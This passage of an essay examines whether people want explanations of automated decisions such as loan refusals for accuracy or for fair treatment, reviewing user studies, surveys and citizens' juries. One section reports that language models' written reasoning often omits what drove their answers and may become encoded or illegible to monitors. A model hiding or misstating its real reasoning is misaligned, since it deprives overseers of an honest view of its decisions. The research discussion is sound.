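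How closely people read could also explain the difference. Bobocel and Zdaniuk discuss the idea that people who are paying attention judge an explanation by its arguments, while others go by cues such as its length or the expertise of whoever gives it. They say this still needs testing for workplace explanations, but it fits the photocopier experiment, in which the empty reason stopped working once the request became a nuisance. Someone who has just been refused a loan will probably read her letter more carefully than a survey participant reads about a stranger's daycare place, so "You did not meet our lending criteria" may do less for her than the German figures suggest.

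## Explanations as a check on whether the system is right

A loan applicant who reads her refusal letter closely may be looking for a mistake. A plausible letter won't help her find one unless she can compare its contents with something she knows.

Suppose the letter gives her income, her recorded debt and the formula. She can first check the inputs, and her receipt shows that the debt figure is €5,000 too high. She can then apply the formula to the lender's figures, which do give a score of 1.5. If the letter had given her score as 0.5, she would know that the lender had either miscalculated or used something it didn't mention. Finally, she can check whether the formula uses factors that ought to matter. Income and debt both seem relevant to whether someone will repay, but a winter birthday would not.

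A mismatch at any of these steps is a reason to doubt the refusal, but finding none is weaker evidence that the refusal was right. Past repayments might support a weight of 2 on debt instead of 3. With that weight, she would score exactly 3 and get the loan even with the wrong debt figure. Both weights look equally reasonable in a letter, so she would need the repayment records to choose between them.

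This kind of check works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its decision. The explanation also has to be detailed enough to show an error like the one in her debt, and the reader has to know the subject. The applicant knows what she owes but not how often people with her score default, while the reverse is true of a credit analyst. A complete and faithful account of a large neural network's decision would run to millions of numbers, which even an expert could not follow.

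### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their best example, someone has to decide whether there is a way through a maze, and an AI answers "yes" and draws the path. She can trace that path in seconds, though finding one herself would take a long time. If it crosses a wall, she knows the explanation is wrong, although there may still be another way through.

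When answers are this easy to check, even a poor system can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly, but whose explanations let her tell when it is right. She accepts its answer for that 10% and gets 80% of the remaining 90% right herself, so together they classify 82% correctly.

Few decisions can be checked from an explanation as easily as a path through a maze. An AI that judges whether film reviews are positive might call a review positive and highlight a sentence about the wonderful special effects, although the review ends in disappointment. The highlighted words did influence the AI and are sensible to look at, but the answer is wrong. An answer can also be right when its explanation is bad, so a reader who rejects the explanation still has to work out the answer from scratch.

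Predictions about people are even harder to verify. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on those details could have shown which borrower would default.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either did alone. They did not in 21 of the other 24, including a lending task and a bail task. In the remaining three they did, but they also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations made answers checkable, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

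They also think that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. This is right for mazes, because a path the AI drew after a lucky guess still proves that there is a way through. But the applicant needs a faithful letter. Nothing in a letter can prove that she would default, so she can only check how the lender decided, and an unfaithful letter would mislead her about that.

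### What people do with wrong advice

Most experiments on this subject test people who use an AI's advice to make a decision, not the people whom the decision affects. In one of the most influential, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version and earned more for correct answers.

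On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Having a person choose the highlights made no significant difference. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

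Newer studies have found much the same with more fluent explanations. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with a language model's answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people who had finished high school to judge an AI's answers to difficult maths and science exam problems. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people assess used car prices with an AI's help. The table shows how often people followed the AI in each study. For the exam problems, it includes only explanations that argued solely in favour of the AI's answer.

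| Study | Right answers accepted, no explanation | Right answers accepted, with explanation | Wrong answers accepted, no explanation | Wrong answers accepted, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (facts) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues (exam problems) | 60.4% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues (car prices) | 69.9% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

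In all three studies, explanations made people readier to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. The increases for wrong answers are small, and the one in the car study could easily be chance. But if the explanations had worked as a check, these figures would have fallen. (People accepted so many wrong answers in the first study partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.)

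Explanations can still raise accuracy overall. In the car study, the AI was right 75% of the time. People decided correctly in about 62% of cases without explanations (0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0) and about 65% with them (0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7). People could have reached 75% by always agreeing with the AI. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have lowered their accuracy slightly, from 47.5% to 46.9%.

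Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate.

Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 50,390 decisions that 1,423 people made with explained AI advice. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with plain advice. Letting people and the AI judge separately and then combining their answers was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, with a gain of three percentage points for the dermatologists.

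Having something to compare the answer with does seem to help. When Kim and colleagues gave people links to sources but no explanation, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but listed about 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

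Palod and colleagues had some success showing people arguments for and against the AI's answer. People who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% among those who saw no explanation. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the difference could well be due to chance.

People can also mistake something uninformative for a check. Some participants in the car study saw separate assessments from the photo and from the written details. By design, the AI was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. But when both supported a wrong answer, seeing them agree reduced the share of people who rejected it from 37.5% to 25.0%.

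The applicant's receipt gives her an advantage over the people in these experiments, who had little information of their own. But she can't judge whether the prediction is sound any better than they could.

This makes people's motives harder to work out. Someone who cares only about accuracy would often do better to ask for records and audit results than for reasons, but she may not know that. Kim and colleagues found that people rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 when the answers came with an explanation, and at 2.81 when they didn't. With an explanation, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer also fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. So a person who asks for an explanation and is satisfied by it may still have wanted accuracy, even if the explanation gave her no real way to check it.

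### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Someone checking a decision needs to know how the model got from input to output, and a chain of thought may not show this even though it appears to. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, and the calculations that produce the answer need not follow it.

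Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning omits something that affected the answer. Palod and colleagues cite several studies which found that written reasoning is not always faithful, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and others. They also cite evidence that the correctness of the reasoning is only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer.

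Readers are poor judges of faithfulness. In the exam experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers. Some participants saw R1's own reasoning, and others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. In 56.5% of cases, participants said that R1's reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 83.0% for V3's argument, even though V3 had played no part in reaching the answer.

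*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better models give reasons that are easier to check. It measured how well a model's stated reasons help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, because a reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without checking anything.

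The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, and the problem was concentrated in their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training, including a late stage that teaches a model to produce responses that people prefer. Before this stage, after reading one model's reasons, the judges caught 72% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that had fooled them without reasons. After the stage, they caught 60%. The judges were language models, though their verdicts agreed moderately well with those of 19 students. Reasons made little difference to the students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without them and 81% with them.

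Changing the style of the reasons didn't help, and neither did adding expressions of confidence or doubt. Zhu and colleagues got improvements by adding outside information, such as fact-check results or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. This fits the finding that people do better with sources.

Future models may also show less reasoning for people to read. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that written reasoning may become unfaithful, encoded or illegible.

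A lender using a language model therefore couldn't treat the model's stated reasons as a record of how it decided, and would have to check them against the model's behaviour. If the stated reason for a refusal is debt, for example, the lender could lower the debt figure and see whether the decision changes.

### Faults that only show inside the model

Explanations may be more useful to the people who build and audit a system than to anyone judging a single answer. Fok and Weld make this point about finding *spurious patterns*, regularities that a model has learned from its data but that won't hold where people use it. For instance, if an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan relies on a mark outside the lung, its developers should be worried.

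In a well-known case from the computer scientist Rich Caruana's work on predicting pneumonia deaths, a model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors gave those patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent away people in great danger. Testing the model's accuracy on the same records would not have revealed the danger, since the pattern held there. Somebody had to look at what the model had learned and know enough medicine to see that it was wrong.

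This is a strong argument for interpretability as a route to accuracy, but it doesn't require a letter to every patient. It also works best when people can read the model itself. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) points out that when separate software is used to explain a black box, its explanations are only approximations, so users have to wonder whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. Such explanations are also incomplete. For example, highlighting part of a breast scan gives a doctor little reason to accept a diagnosis she disagrees with.

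### Testing results as medicines are tested

Someone who wants correct decisions could test a system's results and ignore how it works. The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach for medicine in 2019. According to Hatherley and colleagues, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Doctors use these drugs because they work. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate model for its simplicity when it would lead to more missed diagnoses and there is no evidence that it benefits patients in some other way.

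A lender could test its formula by lending to a random 200 of the people it would normally refuse. If 60 of them default, the default rate among such people is about 30%, give or take six points. That is far above the 10% the lender will accept, so the cut-off works whether or not anyone understands it, and an explanation could not have established that.

But 140 of the 200 repaid. The test supports the rule as a whole, but it can't show whether the applicant would have been one of the 140 or whether her record is out of date. Someone has to look at her file to find that out. The result also applies only to the kind of people and economic conditions the lender tested.

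Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could do patients a lot of good, but they reject the idea that accuracy should always come first. They point out that doctors don't always put it first. One pathologist in a study they cite wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas, and thought it "doesn't have to be very accurate" for that. Doctors may also refuse to use a system they can't understand, in which case its accuracy is wasted. Hatherley and colleagues think this could justify building interpretable systems even if the doctors' preference for them is a prejudice.

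They also argue that an accurate diagnosis benefits patients only if doctors respond to it well, and that people are more inclined to reject good advice from a system that seems opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health than a more accurate one that they don't.

This could be true, but it is as much an argument for better tests as for interpretability. London's comparison with medicines suggests measuring what happens to patients, and the results would reflect how doctors use the system. If patients did better with the interpretable model, the trial would show it, and London would have reason to prefer that model too. The experiments on advice also weaken the case for interpretability, because they suggest that doctors who understand a system's reasoning may follow its advice more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

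The pneumonia model raises a more serious difficulty for London. A trial would have exposed the fault only after patients with asthma had come to harm, but reading the model exposed it beforehand. Medical researchers face the same problem with new drugs, so they look for reasons to expect danger before they run a trial. A sensible policy for AI would likewise be to use interpretability to look for faults before a trial, and then use the trial to determine whether the system works.

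### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

London's argument matters most if interpretable models are less accurate, as many people assume. In 2016 the US Defense Department's research agency described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the hardest to explain.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof that this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists. They contrast it with fairness, where mathematicians have proved that two statistical definitions cannot in general both hold. A similar proof for this trade-off would be hard to find because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition.

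The best-known sceptic is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a bail program that predicts whether defendants will offend again. Rudin found that three rules using only a person's age and number of past crimes were just as accurate. Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy over time, because developers who understand their results can process the data better next time.

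Later work supports Rudin for some kinds of problem. Grote and Buchholz cite research from 2022 and 2024 which found that simple models often match complex ones on tabular data, where the columns have clear meanings such as age or income. But unconstrained, opaque models typically do best on images, at least in benchmark tests. One compromise is a neural network for breast scans that compares parts of an image with typical examples and shows which areas it used. It came close to the best available accuracy, although Grote and Buchholz note that it is interpretable only in a loose sense, since it is neither small nor simple.

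They argue that for some purposes there is no real dilemma even when a gap exists. AlphaFold, for example, is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can check its predictions by experiment, so it makes sense for them to use the most accurate version however opaque it is. This is the same as Fok and Weld's point about mazes, that people need to understand a system less when they have another way to check its answers.

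Grote and Buchholz warn against using user studies to conclude that interpretability doesn't improve decisions and so isn't worth any loss of accuracy, because the participants are seldom experts, lack proper incentives and are new to the system. The first two objections don't apply to every study. *Beyond AI advice* included expert dermatologists, and Bansal et al. and Palod et al. paid people for correct judgments. The third is harder to dismiss, since someone who has used a system for years may learn where it goes wrong.

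Lending mostly involves tabular data, so a lender may be able to have a model that is both accurate and interpretable. Rudin thinks that nobody should use a black box for an important decision without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate. A lender could at least train both kinds on the same records and compare them. If the black box were half a percentage point more accurate, it would make two fewer wrong decisions over 400 applications. An applicant who cares only about accuracy should then prefer the black box, unless being able to read the interpretable model would help people catch more than two mistakes that they would otherwise miss.

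## Which motive is stronger when the two are tested together

An applicant who wants fair treatment, unlike one who cares only about accuracy, may accept a few more mistakes in return for reasons she can understand. Several teams have asked members of the public to choose between a more accurate system and a more interpretable one. They usually ask people to assume that interpretable systems are less accurate, although this may not be true with the kind of data lenders use.

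People say that explanations matter even when a system is accurate. When they have to choose between explanations and accuracy, they often favor accuracy, but how strongly depends on the setting and on how the researchers describe the choice.

### Explanations from an accurate system

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans each read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system was explainable in non-technical terms, "even if it performs accurately". The median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

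Half the participants read that the AI made the decisions, and the other half read that it only advised a person. This made no detectable difference, which is a little surprising if people want explanations because they object to a machine having power over them. But each participant saw only one version, so they had no reason to compare the two.

Two larger studies used samples that matched the American and British populations in age, sex and ethnicity. On average, people rated the importance of explanations at 3.70 and 3.68. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI was sharing out something scarce.

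In those studies, nearly all the decisions about scarce goods also had high stakes. Nussberger and colleagues therefore varied stakes and scarcity separately in an experiment with 84 people, using five decisions, including who gets a vaccine and who gets a standby seat on a flight. High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity added 0.49.

Either motive could explain the effect of stakes, since mistakes and unfair treatment are both worse when more depends on the decision. The effect of scarcity fits legitimacy somewhat better. When there is too little vaccine, even a faultless system has to turn away people who need it, and they may want to know why others came first. But mistakes also do more harm when goods are scarce, because giving a dose to the wrong person leaves someone else without one.

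The researchers asked 261 Americans about four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, to see whether people want explanations less from more accurate systems. Explanations seemed slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level. The best model makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the worst, so if people cared only about accuracy, the ratings should have fallen more.

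This is some evidence that people want explanations for other reasons too. However, they may still want to check a model that gets one decision in ten wrong, or to get advice for next time. Participants in these studies could also call explanations important without giving anything up to get them.

### Making people choose

Nussberger and colleagues asked 112 people to mark their preference on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Zero was the midpoint, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average answer was −0.36, and it was −0.32 when the researchers repeated the study with 1,344 people.

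People leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the goods scarce, which is also when they had rated explanations most important. These results are compatible because someone facing a serious decision may care more about both accuracy and procedural legitimacy, but her concern for accuracy may grow faster. Nussberger and colleagues describe the shift towards accuracy as extremely small in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

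The overall preference for accuracy was modest too. The answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, judging from the published statistics. The averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explainability.

The slider is a poor measure of what people would give up. A loan model that is "not at all accurate" is useless to everybody, however well the lender explains it. Even an applicant who cares mainly about fair treatment would avoid that end of the slider, because she wants the lender to judge her on true facts and sensible grounds. The slider therefore made giving up accuracy look much worse than giving up explanations, since a completely accurate black box would still be useful. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have added to this by defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes".

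The middle of the slider is also hard to interpret. If it stands for a system that is right half the time, that system is no better than a coin toss for yes-or-no decisions. Read literally, an average near the middle would then mean that people gave up a great deal of accuracy to keep some explainability. Most participants probably meant only that both matter. Their answers show which way they leaned, but not how many wrong decisions they would accept in return for an explanation.

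In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered 468 people a choice of three systems. The first was 75% accurate and fully transparent, the second was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate but not transparent at all. Judging from the average and spread of the choices, roughly a third of participants picked each one.

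About a third of the participants gave up 20 percentage points of accuracy for full transparency. For a lender with 400 applicants, that would mean 100 wrong decisions instead of 20. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that people reading explanations would catch few of the 80 extra mistakes. Either these participants valued transparency for something besides catching errors, or they overestimated how many errors it would help them catch.

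Participants were also answering as the organisation choosing the system, not as people subject to its decisions. A bank may want transparency to supervise a system or defend its decisions in court. Hunsicker and colleagues found that people who were generally less trusting of automated systems were more likely to choose transparency, which is consistent with wanting to monitor the system. People who enjoy exploring technology were also more likely to choose it.

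### Hospitals, employers and courts

In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, participants favoured accuracy more when the system would predict a patient's risk of eye disease than when it would screen job applicants, assess borrowers or choose offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, the study's statistical model gives a 41% chance of picking the most accurate system in medicine, compared with 27% in lending. Even so, the setting and the other things the researchers varied explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so most of the disagreement was between people who faced the same situation.

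Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that setting had a larger effect. They studied two *citizens' juries*, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss a policy question before voting. The juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, each had 18 members, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and considering four uses of AI. The table shows how many jurors voted for each system.

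| System | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors favoured accuracy in medicine because it would save lives and avoid wasting donated kidneys. One group compared a patient matched with a kidney to a lottery winner, who only needs to know that she has won. The comparison is reasonable for matched patients but has little bearing on those the system passes over. Jurors might have wanted more explanation if they had thought mainly about the patients passed over.

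The jurors' reasons for preferring explanations elsewhere were mixed. Some thought feedback would help rejected candidates improve. Others doubted that the more accurate systems were really accurate. One thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were subjective, and another doubted that an AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Jurors also hoped explanations would help people find and correct bias. All these reasons are at least partly about getting good results.

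Other reasons were closer to procedural justice. Jurors wanted the police to discuss the decision with the offender and to take feelings and remorse into account. Some jurors therefore seemed to want the offender to have a hearing, but not all 15 votes for the fully explained system in criminal justice were votes for legitimacy over accuracy.

The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the difference between settings. On the medical questions, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from someone who supports people after strokes. On the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not from rejected candidates or offenders. The juries were also small and disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

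A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries on medicine. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), 1,027 Danes each made 12 choices between AI systems for use in hospitals. In a *conjoint survey* like this one, the options differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature counts.

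| Feature of the system | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether a doctor is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well it performs compared with a doctor | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the illnesses are | 1.5% |

Explanation appears to count four times as much as performance, but these weights depend on the options people see. Performance ranged only from as good as a doctor to significantly better, whereas explanations ranged from as good as a doctor's to none at all. Ploug and colleagues accept that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse than a doctor. They left such systems out because they thought hospitals would not use them. The result is therefore that, among systems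 at least as good as a doctor, these Danes cared more about getting an explanation than about further improvement in performance.

This does not fully explain why the juries chose differently. Jurors could choose a system that matched human experts and gave some explanation, but in the two medical cases 64 of their 72 votes went to the more accurate system that gave none. One likely reason is that the jurors were offered a weaker explanation, which listed the factors that mattered without showing how they mattered, while the Danes could choose one as good as a doctor's. The jurors also had days to think and heard evidence that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. The Danes read a short introduction, which warned them that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unjustly.

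The most important feature for the Danes was having a doctor who is responsible, ahead of both explanation and performance. A patient could want this because she expects a doctor to catch the system's mistakes, or because she wants a person who must answer for the decision. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons. If the second reason is common, a choice between accuracy and explanation leaves out much of what people want from a fair procedure.

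### Error rates, unequal treatment and good outcomes

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, used the same method to compare accuracy with equal treatment, which is part of neutrality. About 9,000 Americans chose between two decision-makers. One group compared judges or algorithms that decide who stays in jail before trial, and the other compared bank managers or algorithms that approve loans. For loans, people saw what share of approved borrowers defaulted and what shares of white and of minority applicants the decision-maker refused by mistake.

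The default rate mattered most. Each extra percentage point of defaults made people 4.3 percentage points less likely to choose a decision-maker. An extra point of mistaken refusals reduced that likelihood by 3.6 points if the applicants were from a minority and 2.6 if they were white. An extra point of difference between the two groups reduced it by only 0.8. In the jail version, closing a 20-point gap, the same size as the one between the invented lender's two groups, mattered to people about as much as cutting mistaken detentions by three points in both groups.

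This suggests that people care much more about low error rates than equal ones, but it probably understates their concern for equality. Respondents saw the two rates and had to calculate the gap themselves. They also gave more weight to mistakes about minority applicants, which shows a concern for group treatment that the measure of the gap leaves out. Bansak and Paulson did not include reasons or a hearing among the features, so the survey does not show how people value them. Respondents were also judging as members of the public, and someone the bank has just refused may care less about its default rate.

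When humans and algorithms performed equally well, people preferred a human on average. Bansak and Paulson linked this preference to beliefs about real-life performance. People who thought humans generally decide better tended to choose humans, while a roughly equal number thought algorithms decide better and tended to choose them. Some seemingly principled objections to machines may therefore be doubts about their accuracy.

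Other research on fairness between groups has found a similar pattern. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms designed to reduce unequal effects on different groups. Support fell sharply as these algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

People also judge a decision by how it turns out. In *Artificial fairness?*, 642 people read about a police decision that a human or an algorithm had made and that had succeeded or failed. Trust in the decision-making was about 0.46 points higher after a success than after a failure, and 0.31 points higher for a human than for an algorithm, on a scale where the average was about zero. Fairness heuristic theory predicts that people who know little else about a procedure will judge it by its result, even though a careless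 decision can turn out well by luck.

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people about decisions that companies make with algorithms. Good outcomes made the decisions seem more legitimate. Notices that a company was using an algorithm and statements about its likely impact generally did not. This result counts against the idea that people will accept a decision as long as it comes with some procedure. It is weaker evidence against the relational account, because such a notice doesn't give people reasons or let them put their case. An appeal process, which offers a hearing of sorts, made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate.

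### Hearings and flowcharts in a robot court

Researchers can also add a procedure and see whether people think the decision is fairer, instead of asking them to trade one thing for another. Chen and colleagues did this in the two experiments of *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans. Everyone read about a man who lost his case. In the first experiment, he was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case.

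The judge was either a human or an algorithm, and John either had a hearing or did not. A hearing with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was also either interpretable or not. In the interpretable version, the judge followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered and what would have changed the result. The table shows how much each of these three differences changed the perceived fairness of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 7.

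| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Making the decision interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Replacing the human with an algorithm | −0.47 | −0.58 |

A hearing and an interpretable decision made human and AI judges seem fairer to about the same extent. Together they increased perceived fairness about as much as having a human judge instead of an AI. In the second experiment, people thought an AI that offered both was about as fair as a human who offered neither.

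In the bail case, participants read that the judge could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether defendants would flee or reoffend. Interpretability still made the decision seem fairer, as we would expect if people care about more than accuracy. But participants may not have believed the description, and a flowchart that anyone can follow also makes mistakes easier to find. The hearing is similarly ambiguous because it let the judge assess John's credibility, which might have improved the decision.

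Chen and colleagues found that interpretability helped about as much in the dispute over a camera as in the manslaughter case, whereas the citizens' juries valued explanations very differently in different settings. But the jurors had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, while Chen and colleagues' participants did not and so had no reason to ask whether interpretability was worth a loss of accuracy in a particular case.

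### What the human advantage consists of

Chen and colleagues also investigated why human judges seemed fairer in the second experiment. They asked participants four further questions and used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect works through another factor, called a mediator. Here, people might think an algorithm is less accurate than a human judge, and that might make the procedure seem less fair.

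The simplest way to estimate how much of a fairness gap comes from perceived accuracy is to multiply two numbers. If people think the algorithm is correct 5 percentage points less often than the human, and each point adds 0.03 to perceived fairness, perceived accuracy accounts for 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 of the gap. Chen and colleagues used a more complex model and estimated that accuracy accounted for 0.174 of a total gap of 0.594, or 29.3%.

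| Mediator | What participants judged | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often this judge decides correctly | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | Whether the judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Understanding | Whether the judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Voice | Whether John felt he had a good chance to argue his case | 2.0% |

The researchers call accuracy and thoroughness "hard" factors and understanding and voice "soft" ones. The hard factors account for much more of the gap between human judges and algorithms, so the researchers expect it to shrink or even reverse if algorithms prove more accurate than judges. On this evidence, people who prefer a human judge do so largely because they expect better decisions rather than because only a human can listen to them.

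But the division into hard and soft factors doesn't match the division between accuracy and legitimacy, because considering all the relevant facts is also part of neutrality. Which motive is stronger depends on how we classify the single question about thoroughness. If we count it as procedural, the procedural factors account for 41.3% of the gap and accuracy for 29.3%. If we count it as a sign of accuracy, accuracy accounts for 56.6% and the procedural factors for 14.0%.

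Voice could matter a great deal to fairness despite its small share, because a mediator can explain a gap between two judges only if people think the judges differ on it. In this experiment, humans and algorithms were equally likely to offer a hearing, so John's chance to speak was much the same with either. The hearing itself added 0.29 points, half the gap between a human and an algorithm. In addition, the question about voice asked how John felt, while the others asked what participants themselves thought of the judge.

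Mediation analysis also depends on assumptions that this experiment could not test. Chen and colleagues could not randomly assign beliefs about the judge's accuracy, so they had to assume they had adjusted for everything that affected both those beliefs and the fairness ratings. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, because someone who distrusts courts may think a judge is both unfair and inaccurate. A bad experience with a computer system could have the same effect, but they did not measure that. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and cannot be verified. They needed another assumption to separate the four beliefs, which probably influence one another.

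The order of the questions also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure before they rated the judge's thoroughness, understanding and accuracy. Some may have decided that the algorithm was unfair and then lowered their accuracy ratings to match. If so, perceived unfairness would have caused the low accuracy ratings, rather than the reverse.

These results can be consistent with the experiment by Claudy and colleagues on AI-assisted court rulings, in which feeling respected accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust. Chen and colleagues asked why a human judge seems fairer than an AI, while Claudy and colleagues asked why people trust a ruling more when it is explained. Suppose borrowers think a bank's algorithm makes more mistakes than its loan officers, and a good letter makes them feel respected without changing their minds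 about the algorithm's error rate. They would then prefer the loan officers for their accuracy but still like the letter because it made them feel respected.

Chen and colleagues did not ask about respect, so their figures can't show how it compares with accuracy. A better test would give an explanation to only some refused applicants, and convince half of each group that an independent auditor had found the decision in their case correct. If people who believed the auditor cared about the explanation as much as everyone else did, they could hardly want it in order to catch a mistake.

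## Whether an explanation is owed for a correct decision

Even a perfect version of that test would only show what people want. Someone can want an explanation that nobody owes her, or have a right to one that she doesn't care about. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid much less attention to why anyone should have such a right than to what explanations are and how to build them into AI systems.

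### A lender that never makes a mistake

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a system that refuses exactly those people who would default. Everybody knows the system is never wrong, but nobody can say how it works. The loan applicant gets a one-line refusal. She will never apply for another loan, so she has no use for advice. If the lender still owes her an explanation, accuracy can't be the only ground for demanding one.

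A loan applicant could ask what the system counts as a default. Someone had to decide whether a single late payment qualifies, and a system can apply a harsh definition perfectly. Her question is still about correctness, but a perfect record doesn't answer it because it concerns the lender's standard, not its predictions.

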